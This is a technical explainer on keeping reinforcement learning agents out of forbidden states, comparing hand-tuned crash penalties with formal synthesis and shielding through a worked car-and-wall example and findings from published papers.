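# Keeping a reinforcement learner out of forbidden states: hand-tuned penalties and formal synthesis

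## What a state constraint is and two ways to enforce it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to control something by trial and error. The program, called the learner or agent, observes the current situation, picks an action and receives a number, the reward. Over many repetitions, it shifts towards actions that bring more reward. Engineers apply the method to robots, drones, vehicles and power grids. Nearly all of these have situations they must never enter, such as a drone hitting the ground or a robot arm hitting the person next to it.

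There are two broad ways to keep a learner out of forbidden states. The designer can subtract reward whenever the learner enters one, and tune the amount until the behaviour looks right. Alternatively, an automatic procedure can use a model of the system to compute which actions or policies keep the learner out. Both methods start from the same mathematical description of the problem.

### The decision problem, and a car in front of a wall

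That description, called a Markov decision process, consists of a set of states, a set of actions for each state, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward for each choice. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the system got there. A policy is a rule that assigns each state an action, or a probability for each action.

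The learner's aim is a policy with a high return, which is the sum of rewards over time with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 on each of three steps adds up to 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71. Someone who knows all the transition probabilities can compute the best policy directly, but a reinforcement learner usually does not know them, so it has to try actions and see what happens.

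The running example in this report is a car on a straight road, d cells from a wall, moving at speed v, a whole number from 0 to 3. On each step, the car changes v by −1, 0 or +1, staying within that range, then moves forward v cells at the new speed. It crashes if d falls below 0. Its reward for the step is v/3. From d = 10 and v = 2, the car can speed up to 3, which leaves it at d = 7 with a reward of 1.

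The reward is the distance covered divided by three. It has no term for the wall, so the step that ends in the wall gets the same reward as any other step at that speed.

### Why looking one step ahead is not enough

A state constraint is a requirement that the system never enter a given set of states, called the unsafe set. For the car, the unsafe set is every state with d < 0.

The obvious way to enforce this is a guard that vetoes any action whose next state is unsafe, but such a guard can let the car reach a state where a crash is unavoidable. If the car is at d = 5 and v = 3 and holds its speed, it moves to d = 2, which is not a crash, so the guard allows it. Braking then takes the car to v = 2 and d = 0, still not a crash, but braking again takes it to v = 1 and d = −1, which is a crash. Every other choice from d = 2 hits the wall at least as soon, so by d = 0 the guard has no safe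 action left to allow.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2022) calls a state irrecoverable if it is outside the unsafe set but every sequence of actions from it leads into that set. The paper illustrates this with a drawing of a car that has not yet hit a pedestrian but can no longer avoid it, even by braking. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) uses the example of a car heading for a cliff, which has to slow down long before there is anything abnormal to detect.

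In the wall example, the irrecoverable states are those with d < v(v − 1)/2. The car cannot reverse, and every moving step uses up road, so it can avoid the wall forever only by stopping in time. It stops in the shortest distance by braking as hard as it can, which takes it v − 1 cells, then v − 2, and so on down to 0, for a total of v(v − 1)/2 cells.

| Speed v | Cells needed to stop | Irrecoverable positions |
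|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | none |
| 1 | 0 | none |
| 2 | 1 | d = 0 |
| 3 | 3 | d = 0, 1 or 2 |

However long the road is, it has only these four irrecoverable states.

The states that remain form the viability kernel, the largest set of states from which the system can avoid the unsafe set forever. Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) point out in *Safe Value Functions* that a trajectory can stay inside the kernel indefinitely, but once it leaves, it fails within finite time. The repaired guard therefore checks whether the next state is in the kernel, instead of whether it is a crash. For the car, a new speed of 3 needs at least 6 free cells before the move, a new speed of 2 needs 3, and a new speed of 1 needs 1, so at d = 5 and v = 3 the guard allows only braking.

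The kernel is easy to confuse with two related ideas, invariant sets and the feasible set of a policy. An invariant set is any set of states that the system can always stay in with suitable actions. The kernel is the largest invariant set that avoids the crash states, but there are smaller ones, such as all the states with d ≥ 0 and v at most 1. Staying in that set keeps the car safe but slow. A policy's feasible set contains the states from which that particular policy will keep the car safe. It can be much smaller than the kernel, which includes every state from which any choice of actions could keep the car safe. For example, a policy that always holds its speed has a tiny feasible set because it is safe only if the car is already parked. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) also distinguishes a policy's feasible set from the set of states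 that satisfy the constraint right now.

The designer normally specifies only the unsafe states. Thomas and colleagues do not ask for a list of irrecoverable states, because writing one requires knowing the dynamics. They assume only that once the system enters an irrecoverable state, it will reach an unsafe one within some fixed number of steps, which is two for the car.

In a random system, the kernel can be defined in several ways. *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) defines it as the states from which the system can avoid failure "almost surely", meaning with probability 1. Suppose each attempt to brake fails with probability 0.01 and leaves the speed unchanged. Then only a parked car is in the kernel, because a moving car's brakes could fail on every remaining step. At d = 20 and v = 1, this would take 21 failures in a row, which has a probability of about 10⁻⁴² but is still possible.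 *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is stricter still and requires a policy that works against any disturbance an adversary might choose. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a looser definition, with a kernel that covers a finite horizon and tolerates a small probability of failure. A designer whose system has any noise has to choose one of these definitions before "never crash" has a definite meaning.

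### Writing the constraint down

Most constraints on physical systems have simple geometry. Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*, build theirs from a few parts:

- a box, which bounds each state variable separately, aᵢ ≤ xᵢ ≤ bᵢ;
- a polytope, a region with flat sides given by a list of linear inequalities, Ax ≤ b;
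- an obstacle, which is a box or polytope that the state must stay out of.

The safe region is the set of states inside every region the learner must stay in and outside every obstacle, so it can easily have holes and corners. The tasks in Safety Gymnasium, a common set of test environments, fit this pattern. According to *SB-TRPO* (2025), violations in these tasks include touching or displacing hazards, leaving a safe region and exceeding a speed limit.

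The car's constraint is a box with one side that matters, d ≥ 0. Its kernel is d ≥ v(v − 1)/2, which on whole numbers is equivalent to d ≥ 0 together with d ≥ 2v − 3. The kernel therefore has a slanted side that the designer never wrote. This is typical, because the unsafe set is defined by position, but the dynamics make staying out of it depend on speed too.

Programs usually represent the constraint as a function whose sign shows whether a state is safe, but the literature has no fixed convention for which sign means safe. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (Yun, Li and Azizan, 2026) treats a state as safe when h(x) ≥ 0, while *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) uses c ≤ 0. A formula copied from one paper into code based on another may therefore need its sign flipped.

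Some rules cannot be defined as a region of states because they depend on the past. Alshiekh and colleagues contrast a rule that a water tank must never fall below one litre with a rule that a valve, once open, must stay open for at least three seconds. The current water level is enough to check the first rule, but checking the second requires a record of when the valve opened.

The standard remedy is to make that memory part of the state. Take the rule "never enter B after A". A finite automaton, a small machine that moves between a few labelled conditions as events arrive, can keep track of it with three of them:

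1. It starts in "waiting" and stays there until the system enters A.
2. Entering A moves it to "armed".
3. Entering B while it is armed moves it to "violated", which it never leaves.

The designer then pairs the system's state with the automaton's state and treats each pair as one state of a larger decision process. The unsafe set is every pair that contains "violated", so the rule about history becomes an ordinary state constraint. In *Formal Methods for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Goodall, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026) state as a theorem that, under any policy, the probability of obeying the rule is one minus the probability of reaching an unsafe pair.

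Suppose the car must never travel at speed 3 after it has stopped. At d = 6 and v = 2, speeding up breaks this rule only if the car has stopped before. A policy that depends only on d and v must treat both cases the same. Adding the automaton's state fixes this, but can result in up to three times as many states.

People often write such rules in linear temporal logic, a notation in which G means "always" and X means "at the next step". The rule above becomes G(A → X G ¬B), which means that whenever A holds, B is false at every later step. The construction works for safety rules, which are rules whose violations can always be detected after finitely many steps. "The car eventually arrives" is not a safety rule, because no finite amount of driving can show that the car will never arrive.

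The extra memory also helps a learner that is only penalized for violations. In *Formal Language Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, Quint, Xu and colleagues (2019) fed the automaton's state to the policy network in twelve tasks from Safety Gym, the predecessor of Safety Gymnasium. In nine of them, the learner committed fewer violations late in training than it did without this input. The result is old and the gains were uneven, but the reason for them still holds: a learner can hardly avoid a violation that it cannot anticipate.

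### Soft, probabilistic and hard

Brunke and colleagues sort enforcement into three levels. A hard constraint holds at every step of every run. A probabilistic constraint holds with at least a stated probability. Training merely encourages the system to respect a soft constraint.

Hard constraints restrict where the system can start. Yun and colleagues require theirs to hold at every step from every initial state in a given set. No method can meet that requirement if the set includes the state d = 2, v = 3, so all the initial states must lie in the kernel.

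"Probabilistic" safety has two different meanings. Brunke and colleagues require the constraint to hold at each step with probability at least p, while Goodall and colleagues require the whole run to obey the rule with probability at least 1 − ε. If failures on different steps are independent, a car that is safe with probability 0.999 per step has about a 37% chance of staying safe for 1,000 steps. A designer who reads "99.9% safe" therefore needs to know which definition the figure refers to.

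Soft enforcement includes the plain penalty and the constrained Markov decision process, which maximises return while keeping an expected cost below a limit. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) gives the version for state constraints, in which the cost is the expected discounted number of visits to the unsafe set. Goodall and colleagues object that this limits an average rather than each run, and that discounting lets a policy delay its violations. For example, with a cost discount of 0.99, a crash at step 500 counts as 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.007. A policy that is certain to crash at that step, and ends the run there, therefore satisfies a limit of 0.01.

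Averaging over starting states also hides failures. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contrasts a single limit on expected cost with constraints that must hold from each initial state. A car that always crashes from one starting point in a hundred, and never from the rest, can meet the limit on expected cost but violates the constraint for that starting point.

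An expected-cost limit can still provide a useful guarantee. Wachi and colleagues note that the probability of ever entering the unsafe set is at most the expected number of visits, so without discounting, a limit of 0.01 caps the chance of a crash at 1%. Experimenters often use much higher limits, and Quint and colleagues set theirs at 25. At a limit of exactly zero, the distinction between soft and hard constraints disappears in theory, because Massiani and colleagues show that even the discounted cost is zero only for a policy that never enters the unsafe set. The training remains soft, however, because it pushes a measured cost towards the limit without proving that it got there.

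### During training and after it

A learner can break a constraint thousands of times during training and still produce a final policy that respects it. Wachi and colleagues therefore record separately whether each algorithm they survey guarantees safety during training and whether it guarantees safety after convergence. They list the method of Thomas and colleagues, which combines a penalty with a learned model, as guaranteeing safety only after convergence. Alshiekh and colleagues include both safety during training and safety afterward in their definition of safe reinforcement learning.

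A learner that relies on trial and error, with no model and no outside help, has to hit a wall before it has any evidence that hitting walls is penalized. This approach is good enough for many projects in a simulator, where a collision wastes only a little computing time, but the collisions rule it out for a physical car.

The two ways of enforcing a constraint also differ in when they act. Quint and colleagues observe that changing the reward works only during training, while a mechanism that blocks actions can run during training, deployment or both. After training, a penalty affects the agent's behavior only through its effect on the learned policy.

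### The penalty route

To enforce the constraint with a penalty, the designer replaces the reward r with r − p whenever the system is in the unsafe set, and leaves the rest of the training unchanged. *FAITH* (2026) gives a graded variant in which the penalty grows with the depth of the violation. The designer has to choose the penalty and supply a way to detect violations, but doesn't need a model or have to work out which states are irrecoverable. Because the return includes future rewards, a crash two steps ahead lowers the value of being at d = 2 and v = 3, and a learner that estimates those values well will avoid that state. Massiani and colleagues prove that, for deterministic systems, some finite penalty always makes the optimal policies both safe from every state in the kernel and as good at the task as the constraint permits, and that any larger penalty does too. The size needed depends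 on the rewards, the discount factor and the dynamics. The theorem is about optimal policies, and a trained network only approximates one, so the enforcement stays soft however large the penalty is.

### The synthesis route

Formal synthesis computes a policy, or a set of allowed actions, that provably meets a specification on a given model. For a state constraint, this means finding the kernel, or an invariant set inside it, and permitting only actions that keep the state there. A shield is a component that enforces the result by blocking or replacing the learner's actions. Within those limits, the learner can still maximize reward. The designer doesn't have to choose a penalty for a crash, but must supply a model of how actions change the state. For the car, that model is its two rules of motion. For a real vehicle, Alshiekh and colleagues accept a coarse model if it is conservative, meaning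 that it allows for everything the real system might do.

The guarantee is only as good as that model. According to Goodall and colleagues, exactly known dynamics can support a hard guarantee, known transition probabilities can support a bound on the risk, and a model learned from data can support only a statement made with high confidence. In *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, le Court et al. (2025) prove safety both in training and at test time, assuming the dynamics relevant to safety are known. Bouvier (2024) notes in *Safety in Reinforcement Learning* that precise models are typically missing in the settings where people turn to reinforcement learning. Yun and colleagues describe a second obstacle, which is that explicitly constructing invariant sets scales poorly with the number of state variables. They present results with up to ten variables, a range where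 they say earlier provably safe methods struggle.

Synthesis still requires tuning. *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that one penalty weight did not suit all of its test tasks, and filtered the learner's actions instead. It also reports that the filter's constraints and safety margin had to be tuned for each task. Unlike a penalty of 50, however, synthesis gives the designer an explicit protected set that someone else can inspect and try to certify.

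## Choosing the size of a penalty

A penalty makes the best policy safe when every plan that ends in a crash has a lower return than the best plan that avoids one. The penalty must be larger when the learner can collect more reward before the crash, and when discounting shrinks the penalty more by the time it is applied.

Take the car at d = 5 and v = 3, with γ = 0.9. Its best safe plan is to drive at speeds 2, 2 and 1 and then stop, which leaves it at d = 0:

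return = 2/3 + 0.9 × 2/3 + 0.81 × 1/3 = 1.54

The best crashing plan is to drive at speeds 3, 2 and 3. Slowing down in the middle fits in one more step of driving before the impact:

return before the penalty = 1 + 0.9 × 2/3 + 0.81 × 1 = 2.41

Suppose the designer subtracts a one-time penalty P on the next step, when the car is in the unsafe set. Three steps have passed by then, so discounting reduces P to 0.9³ × P, or 0.729P. The safe plan is better if 2.41 − 0.729P is less than 1.54, so P has to be more than about 1.2.

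The car can make a fatal choice only within five cells of the wall, so this comparison is easy to repeat for every such choice. None of the others needs a larger penalty. A penalty of 1.2 therefore makes the best policy safe from every state in the kernel, however long the road is.

This calculation used the exact dynamics, the kernel and the return of the best safe plan. Anyone who knows all three could forbid the unsafe actions directly, without a penalty, so a useful rule for choosing the penalty has to require less information.

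### A bound from the reward range and the time to failure

Thomas and colleagues prove a rule that needs only four numbers: the highest reward r_max, the lowest reward r_min, the discount factor γ, and H, the number of steps within which a violation must follow an unsafe action. An unsafe action is one that leads to an unsafe or irrecoverable state. In their setup, a system that enters the unsafe set stays there and receives a reward of −C on every step, which is equivalent to a single penalty of C/(1 − γ).

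The proof compares the best possible outcome of an unsafe action with the worst possible outcome of a safe one:

1. After an unsafe action, the system can earn at most r_max on each of H steps, followed by −C for ever. Its return is at most [r_max(1 − γ^H) − Cγ^H]/(1 − γ).
2. After a safe action, the system can stay safe for ever. Even if it earns only r_min on every step, its return is r_min/(1 − γ).
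3. The safe action is certain to be better if the first quantity is smaller than the second. Multiplying both by 1 − γ and rearranging gives

C > (r_max − r_min)/γ^H − r_max

Under any such C, the best policy takes a safe action in every state that has one. The proof assumes deterministic dynamics and a finite H, and the finite H rules out systems that can put off an inevitable failure for an arbitrarily long time. Thomas and colleagues sketched a version for random dynamics but did not test it.

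For the car, r_max is 1 and r_min is 0. If it holds its speed at d = 5 and v = 3 and then brakes as hard as it can, it crashes on the third step, so H = 3. The bound is then C > 1/0.729 − 1, or 0.37 per step, which is equivalent to a single penalty of 3.7. This is about three times the penalty needed, because the bound assumes that the crashing car drives at full speed for all three steps, which would earn 2.71 instead of 2.41, and that the safe car earns nothing.

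H is easy to miscount because the assumption, as Thomas and colleagues state it, counts from the irrecoverable state, while their proof counts from the unsafe action, one step earlier. Counting from the irrecoverable state gives H = 2 and C > 0.23 for the car, which happens to be enough. But in a system where an unsafe action leads to three rewards of 1 and then a violation, while every safe plan earns 0, the shorter count would permit C = 0.3, equivalent to a single penalty of 3 at the violation. The crashing plan's return is then 2.71 − 0.729 × 3 = 0.52, so crashing is the best policy.

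The bound also depends on where the designer sets the zero of the reward scale. If the designer subtracts 1 from every reward to encourage the car to hurry, the rewards run from −1 to 0 and the bound rises from 0.37 to 1.37 per step, because driving now brings negative rewards and a crash ends them. A constant bonus for every step without a crash lowers the bound. With a bonus above 0.37 per step, the car's best policy is safe even without a crash penalty, because a crash forfeits all the later bonuses.

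### How quickly the bound grows

Each extra step before the violation multiplies the first term of the bound by 1/γ, so the bound grows exponentially with H. The table shows this for rewards between 0 and 1.

| H | C per step, γ = 0.9 | As a single sum | C per step, γ = 0.99 | As a single sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.37 | 3.7 | 0.03 | 3.1 |
| 10 | 1.87 | 18.7 | 0.11 | 10.6 |
| 100 | 37,600 | 376,000 | 1.73 | 173 |

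With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, a penalty 100 steps away counts for less than a thirty-thousandth of its size, so it has to be enormous to affect the current action. The same penalty still counts for more than a third of its size when γ = 0.99. Massiani and colleagues describe this effect as a ratio between the time to failure and how far ahead the learner effectively looks.

Raising γ is therefore one way to keep the penalty small, but it also changes the task, because a learner with a higher γ gives up more reward now for reward later. Massiani and colleagues also show that raising γ can increase the required penalty when safe states have negative rewards, because the learner gives more weight to the future negative rewards it would receive by staying safe.

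They also suggest shrinking the penalty by applying it earlier. When one irrecoverable state leads to another, penalizing the first shortens the delay. If the car's designer treated its four irrecoverable states as unsafe too, H would fall to 1 and the bound on a one-time penalty would fall to 1.1. This requires knowing which states are irrecoverable.

### Why any larger penalty also works

The theorem of Massiani and colleagues, that every penalty above a finite threshold is both safe and harmless to the task, needs the same two assumptions as the bound: deterministic dynamics and a limited time to failure. From any state outside the kernel, the system incurs the penalty within a fixed time, so the value of being there falls without limit as the penalty grows. The penalty does not affect the return of the best safe plan from a state inside the kernel. Above some penalty size, leaving the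 kernel is therefore worse than staying, whatever reward the system could collect on the way out. Any plan that leaves the kernel is then suboptimal, because a plan that follows the same path up to the last safe moment and then stays inside has a higher return.

That leaves only plans that never incur the penalty, and the best of these is the one with the highest return under the original reward. Doubling the penalty lowers the return only of plans that were already ruled out.

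Their formula for a sufficient penalty in discrete time is

p* = [R(1 − γ^(T+1))/(1 − γ) + (r_out − r_in)/γ − V_min]/γ^T

Here T is the longest time to failure from an irrecoverable state, and R is the highest reward available outside the kernel. The highest reward for an unsafe action is r_out, and the lowest reward for a safe one is r_in. V_min is the return of the best safe plan from the worst state in the kernel. For the car, T is 2 and V_min is 0, the value of being parked against the wall. The formula gives (2.71 + 1.11)/0.81, or about 4.7. This is exactly 1 more than the bound of Thomas and colleagues, because Massiani and colleagues let the system collect one more reward in the crash state.

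A larger penalty therefore does not create a safety margin. Whether the penalty for a crash is 2 or 2 million, the car's best policy from d = 5 and v = 3 is to stop right against the wall. *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026) reports a similar result for a learner that had to reach a goal without hitting a pillar. With the collision penalty raised to 5, the learner passed the pillar with about 10 mm to spare, indistinguishable from its clearance at the default penalty. When the pillar was much wider than in training, only one of ten training runs still succeeded at least half the time. A designer who wants clearance should include it in the unsafe set, for example by forbidding d < 1 instead of d < 0.

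### Where a finite penalty is not enough

The theorem does not cover every learner or model, even when the dynamics are deterministic. One exception is soft actor-critic (SAC), a widely used algorithm that rewards the policy for keeping its actions random. *Viability of Future Actions* proves that no finite penalty makes SAC reproduce the constrained problem exactly, because its optimal policy gives every action some probability, including the unsafe ones. If the penalty exceeds a finite threshold, however, the policy's most likely action is always safe, and designers often deploy that action after training.

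Suppose the crash penalty is 3.7 and the car is again at d = 5 and v = 3. Braking leads to a return of 1.54, and holding speed to −0.30 at best. At a temperature of 0.5, and ignoring the extra reward for randomness on later steps, SAC's optimal policy would hold speed about 2.5% of the time. Holding speed makes a crash unavoidable, so the car would crash about once in every 40 passes through this state, even though the penalty is three times as large as an ordinary learner needs there. A higher temperature would make crashes more frequent, so the penalty has to grow with the temperature.

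Smooth models in continuous time are a second exception. Massiani and colleagues point out that a bounded time to failure conflicts with the standard assumption of Lipschitz dynamics, under which nearby states move in similar ways. They argue that this conflict often reflects a flaw in the model. For instance, a common model of walking allows falls that take infinitely many steps, which doesn't happen with real robots or people.

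For models that do satisfy the Lipschitz assumption, Kim, Jang and Kim (2026), in *Penalty-Uniform Localization for State-Constrained Policy Iteration*, use a penalty proportional to the system's distance from the safe region. As the penalty weight grows without limit, the best value in the penalized problem approaches the best value in the constrained problem, but at any finite weight the system may still leave the safe region.

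The shape of the penalty also matters. *CSPO* (2026) notes that when the penalty is a function of how far the expected cost exceeds its limit, smooth choices such as a square typically match the constrained problem only as the weight goes to infinity. A square is almost flat near zero, so it barely penalizes very small violations. A fixed penalty for each visit to the unsafe set avoids this problem.

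### Why the threshold is usually out of reach

Massiani and colleagues' formula requires at least as much knowledge as synthesis does, because two of its inputs, T and V_min, are hard to get. To find T, the designer must identify the irrecoverable states and the longest possible delay before failure from any of them, which requires knowing the dynamics and, in effect, the kernel. Finding V_min means solving the constrained problem itself.

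Other branches of optimization have the same difficulty. *Reinforcement Learning based Constrained Optimal Control* (2025) describes a penalty method that is equivalent to the constrained problem once the penalty factor exceeds the largest Lagrange multiplier. A Lagrange multiplier measures how much the objective would improve if the constraint were slightly looser, and calculating it normally requires solving the constrained problem first.

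Guessing from the size of the rewards is unreliable. Massiani and colleagues simulated a satellite that had to stay close enough for radio contact without crashing, with γ = 0.6, and calculated the threshold for several reward functions:

- With a reward of 1 for holding the target orbit and 0 otherwise, any positive penalty was enough.
- With a reward of 1 for being near the target distance at any speed, the penalty had to be 111. This reward also pays out in states where the satellite is already moving too fast to save.
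- With a cost for high speed and for using the thruster, it had to be 136. Some safe states are expensive under this reward, which makes failure relatively attractive.

The rewards in all three cases were between −2 and 1.

The bound of Thomas and colleagues is more practical because it replaces V_min with the lowest possible reward and works with any overestimate of H. An engineer may well know how long a car takes to stop without knowing the exact boundary of its kernel. Overestimating H never makes the best policy unsafe, but the table shows that it can make the penalty much larger. At γ = 0.9, a cautious guess of H = 100 for the car would make the penalty about 300,000 times larger than necessary.

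### SMBPO: putting the bound into an algorithm

Thomas and colleagues built their bound into an algorithm called Safe Model-Based Policy Optimization (SMBPO). It learns a model of the system and trains the policy partly on short runs inside that model, so that the learner can encounter many of its crashes there instead of in the real environment. Each round has five steps:

1. The learner runs one episode with its current policy and stores what happened.
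2. It retrains a group of neural networks to predict the next state and reward.
3. It takes the lowest and highest rewards seen so far and recalculates C from the bound.
4. Starting from stored states, it generates runs of H steps inside the model, picking one of the networks at random for each prediction.
5. It updates its value estimates and policy with SAC, using 10% real data and 90% model data. Any step into the unsafe set leads to a value of −C/(1 − γ).

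Thomas and colleagues used H = 10 and γ = 0.99 throughout. If the lowest reward is 0, those settings make C about 0.11 times the highest reward. The bound depends on the true range of rewards, so C can be too low early in training, before the learner has found the most rewarding behavior.

They also prove a safety result for imperfect models. It assumes the model predicts a set of possible next states that always includes the true one, and that the learner values each action by the worst state in the set. If some action has a value of at least r_min/(1 − γ), then the action with the highest value is safe. In the experiments, however, averaging over the networks worked better than taking the worst prediction, which they thought was too cautious and hurt exploration. The guarantee therefore does not apply to the version they tested.

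That version controlled four simulated robots: a one-legged hopper, a two-legged "cheetah", a four-legged "ant" and a humanoid. Each robot earned reward for moving forward and lost a little for effort. A violation, which ended the episode, meant falling over or, for the cheetah, touching the ground with its head. The standard versions of some of these tasks include a bonus for every step the robot stays upright. Thomas and colleagues removed it because, as with the car, it acts as a hidden safety penalty.

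The experiments compared SMBPO with six alternatives, using five random seeds for each algorithm. Two were versions of MBPO, the algorithm SMBPO extends, one with C = 0 and the other with the upright bonus restored. The other four were model-free. One of these switched to a separate recovery policy when it predicted danger, and three used an estimate of risk to constrain or penalize the policy. SMBPO earned similar or better returns than the model-free methods with far fewer violations. Plain MBPO learned about as quickly as SMBPO but had more violations.

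Comparing SMBPO with plain MBPO gives the best evidence about the penalty, because the two algorithms differ only in C. The model-free methods could not practice crashes inside a model, so their extra violations may have little to do with how they penalized risk. Even with SMBPO, the robots still entered the unsafe set during training.

Thomas and colleagues also tested several fixed values of C, set by hand. With larger values, the robots committed substantially fewer violations but learned the task more slowly. The theorem of Massiani and colleagues does not predict this slowdown, because it describes only the optimal policy, not how long a learner takes to find it.

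### Why a larger penalty slows learning

In more recent experiments, Yun and colleagues found a drawback that remains after training. They trained SAC with either a low or a high penalty on a simulated vehicle that had to follow a winding path without leaving its lane. The path went outside the lane in places, so the vehicle had to cut corners. They trained each version ten times and tested each run on 1,000 episodes.

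| Method | Safe episodes | Typical sideways error |
|---|---|---|
| SAC, low penalty | 1.8% | 0.53 m |
| SAC, high penalty | 100% | 1.11 m |
| Yun and colleagues' safeguarded policy | 100% | 0.53 m |

In theory, a penalty large enough to keep the learner out of forbidden states worsens performance no more than the constraint itself does. The safeguarded policy met the constraint with an error of 0.53 m. The policy trained with the high penalty was also safe, but its error was about twice as large, so it was far from the best safe policy.

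Part of the explanation is that a learner makes mistakes while it is learning. Suppose the car still crashes on one in 20 of its trips towards the wall. With a penalty of 3.7, those crashes reduce its return by less than 0.2 per trip on average, which the reward for driving outweighs. With a penalty of 376,000, they can reduce its return by thousands per trip, while the return from driving can never exceed 10. Until its control improves, the learner does better by staying parked, where it gets no practice at driving.

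Even a small penalty can have this effect. In *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026) trained six kinds of network to cross a grid along an invisible path, with a reward of 1 for success. A learner could find the path only by stepping off it and being sent back. They added a penalty of 1/128 for each step off the path, which left the best policy unchanged because a learner that knows the path never incurs the penalty. The networks had succeeded in 6% to 20% of test episodes before the penalty was added, and all six fell to zero afterward. Adding a reward for visiting new places raised the five networks with memory to between 13% and 59%, so the penalty had stopped them from exploring rather than made the task impossible. This was not a safety task, but a learner faces a similar problem if it has to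 get close to a wall to find the safe limit.

The other part of the explanation is numerical. A neural network uses the same parameters to estimate the values of safe and unsafe states, so an error in one estimate can cause an error in the other. Massiani and colleagues say this is why their analysis fails when a network approximates the values. From d = 5 and v = 3, the car's best safe plan earns 1.54, while braking to a stop as soon as possible earns 0.97, so the network has to detect a difference of 0.57 to learn the better plan. A 1% error in its estimate of a crash's value is 0.04 with a penalty of 3.7, but 3,760 with a penalty of 376,000. *CSPO* adds that large penalty weights can make the policy updates noisier, because a few rare crashes dominate the average.

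For these reasons, Massiani and colleagues expect the smallest sufficient penalty to work best in practice, even though every larger one is equally good in theory. The bound of Thomas and colleagues, computed with a realistic estimate of H, gives a reasonable starting point, which is 3.7 for the car.

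## How a hand-tuned penalty goes wrong and how it shows

A penalty that starts from a sound bound can still be wrong for a particular learner. The training curves often show what is wrong if the designer plots task reward and violations separately. A single curve of reward minus penalties can rise because the car drives better or because it crashes less. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) similarly recommends reporting the return both with and without any reward that a designer adds to guide learning.

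| Problem | What the curves show | Usual repair |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty too small | Task reward rises while violations level off above zero | Raise the penalty |
| Penalty too large | Violations and task reward both fall to almost nothing | Lower it, or start low and raise it during training |
| Penalty felt only after a crash | Violations stay high for a long time before they fall | Penalize risky choices near unsafe states too |
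| Task reward rescaled | Violations jump after a change to the reward code | Multiply the penalty by the same factor |
| Several penalties interacting | One kind of violation falls while another rises | Plot each one separately and remove overlaps |
| "Alive bonus" in the reward | Violations are low even with the penalty set to zero | Remove the bonus or count it as part of the penalty |
| Unfamiliar states after training | Nothing | Test in new situations |

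### When every trip carries some risk

In a deterministic system, a large enough penalty rules out crashing without changing which safe plan is best. But if every way of moving carries some risk of a crash, a large penalty can also rule out moving.

Suppose a vehicle has three options, and it keeps the reward for its trip whether or not it crashes.

| Option | Reward | Crash risk | Expected return with penalty P |
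|---|---|---|---|
| Stay put | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Careful route | 10 | 0.0005 | 10 − 0.0005P |
| Shortcut | 11 | 0.0015 | 11 − 0.0015P |

The careful route scores higher than the shortcut if 0.001P is more than 1, so the penalty P has to be above 1,000. It scores higher than staying put if 0.0005P is less than 10, so P has to be below 20,000. The vehicle takes the shortcut at a penalty of 500, takes the careful route at 5,000, and stays put at 50,000.

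Now suppose the road is more dangerous, with risks of 0.010 for the careful route and 0.011 for the shortcut. The difference in risk is still 0.001, so the lower limit is still 1,000, but the upper limit is now 10/0.010, which is also 1,000. No penalty therefore makes the careful route the best choice. The vehicle takes the shortcut if the penalty is below 1,000 and stays put if it is above 1,000. At exactly 1,000, all three options are worth 0.

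A vehicle that took the shortcut on ten days out of eleven and stayed at home on the other would have an average reward of 10 and an average risk of 0.010, the same as for the careful route. The expected return depends only on those two averages, so the careful route can never beat both the shortcut and staying at home. The designer has to change something other than the penalty, for example by making the careful route safer or by blocking the shortcut.

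The sketch that Thomas and colleagues give for random systems has the same difficulty. It treats an action as safe if the risk of ever crashing after it can be kept below some threshold p. Its penalty formula makes sense only if qγ^H is greater than p, where q is the smallest probability that an unsafe action leads to a crash within H steps. But they also note that q cannot be greater than p, so the condition never holds when γ is below 1. This is what the three routes would suggest, because one action's risk can be just under p and another's just over it, and no fixed penalty makes such a small difference in risk outweigh every possible difference in reward.

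### Too small: published driving rewards

Any penalty implies a crash rate that the designer is willing to accept. If a trip adds 10 to the reward and a crash subtracts 1,000, driving is better than staying parked as long as the car crashes on fewer than one trip in 100.

Knox and colleagues applied this test to published research on autonomous driving. They reviewed 19 papers and examined ten in detail, often by writing to the researchers. They had enough information to calculate returns for nine of the ten. They first compared a car that stays parked with one that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. In seven of the nine papers, the car that crashed had the higher return.

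They then calculated how far a car would have to drive between crashes before driving earned more reward than parking under each reward function. Even under the strictest of the nine, driving would still earn more than parking for a policy that crashed about 2,000 times as often as their rough estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old in the United States. Only one of the nine papers was about a racing video game, where real-world standards don't apply.

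All eight research teams that described their process to Knox and colleagues had tuned the reward by trial and error until the learned behavior was satisfactory. This fits the penalty to one algorithm and one length of training. Knox and colleagues suspect that designers then train the final version for longer than they did while tuning, so a penalty that looked large enough in a short run may be too small in the final one.

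Large differences between training runs are another warning sign. When Yun and colleagues trained a simulated quadrotor to fly a loop under a ceiling, the low-penalty version was safe in 47.3% of test episodes overall, but the 95% confidence interval for a typical training run ranged from 7% to 90%.

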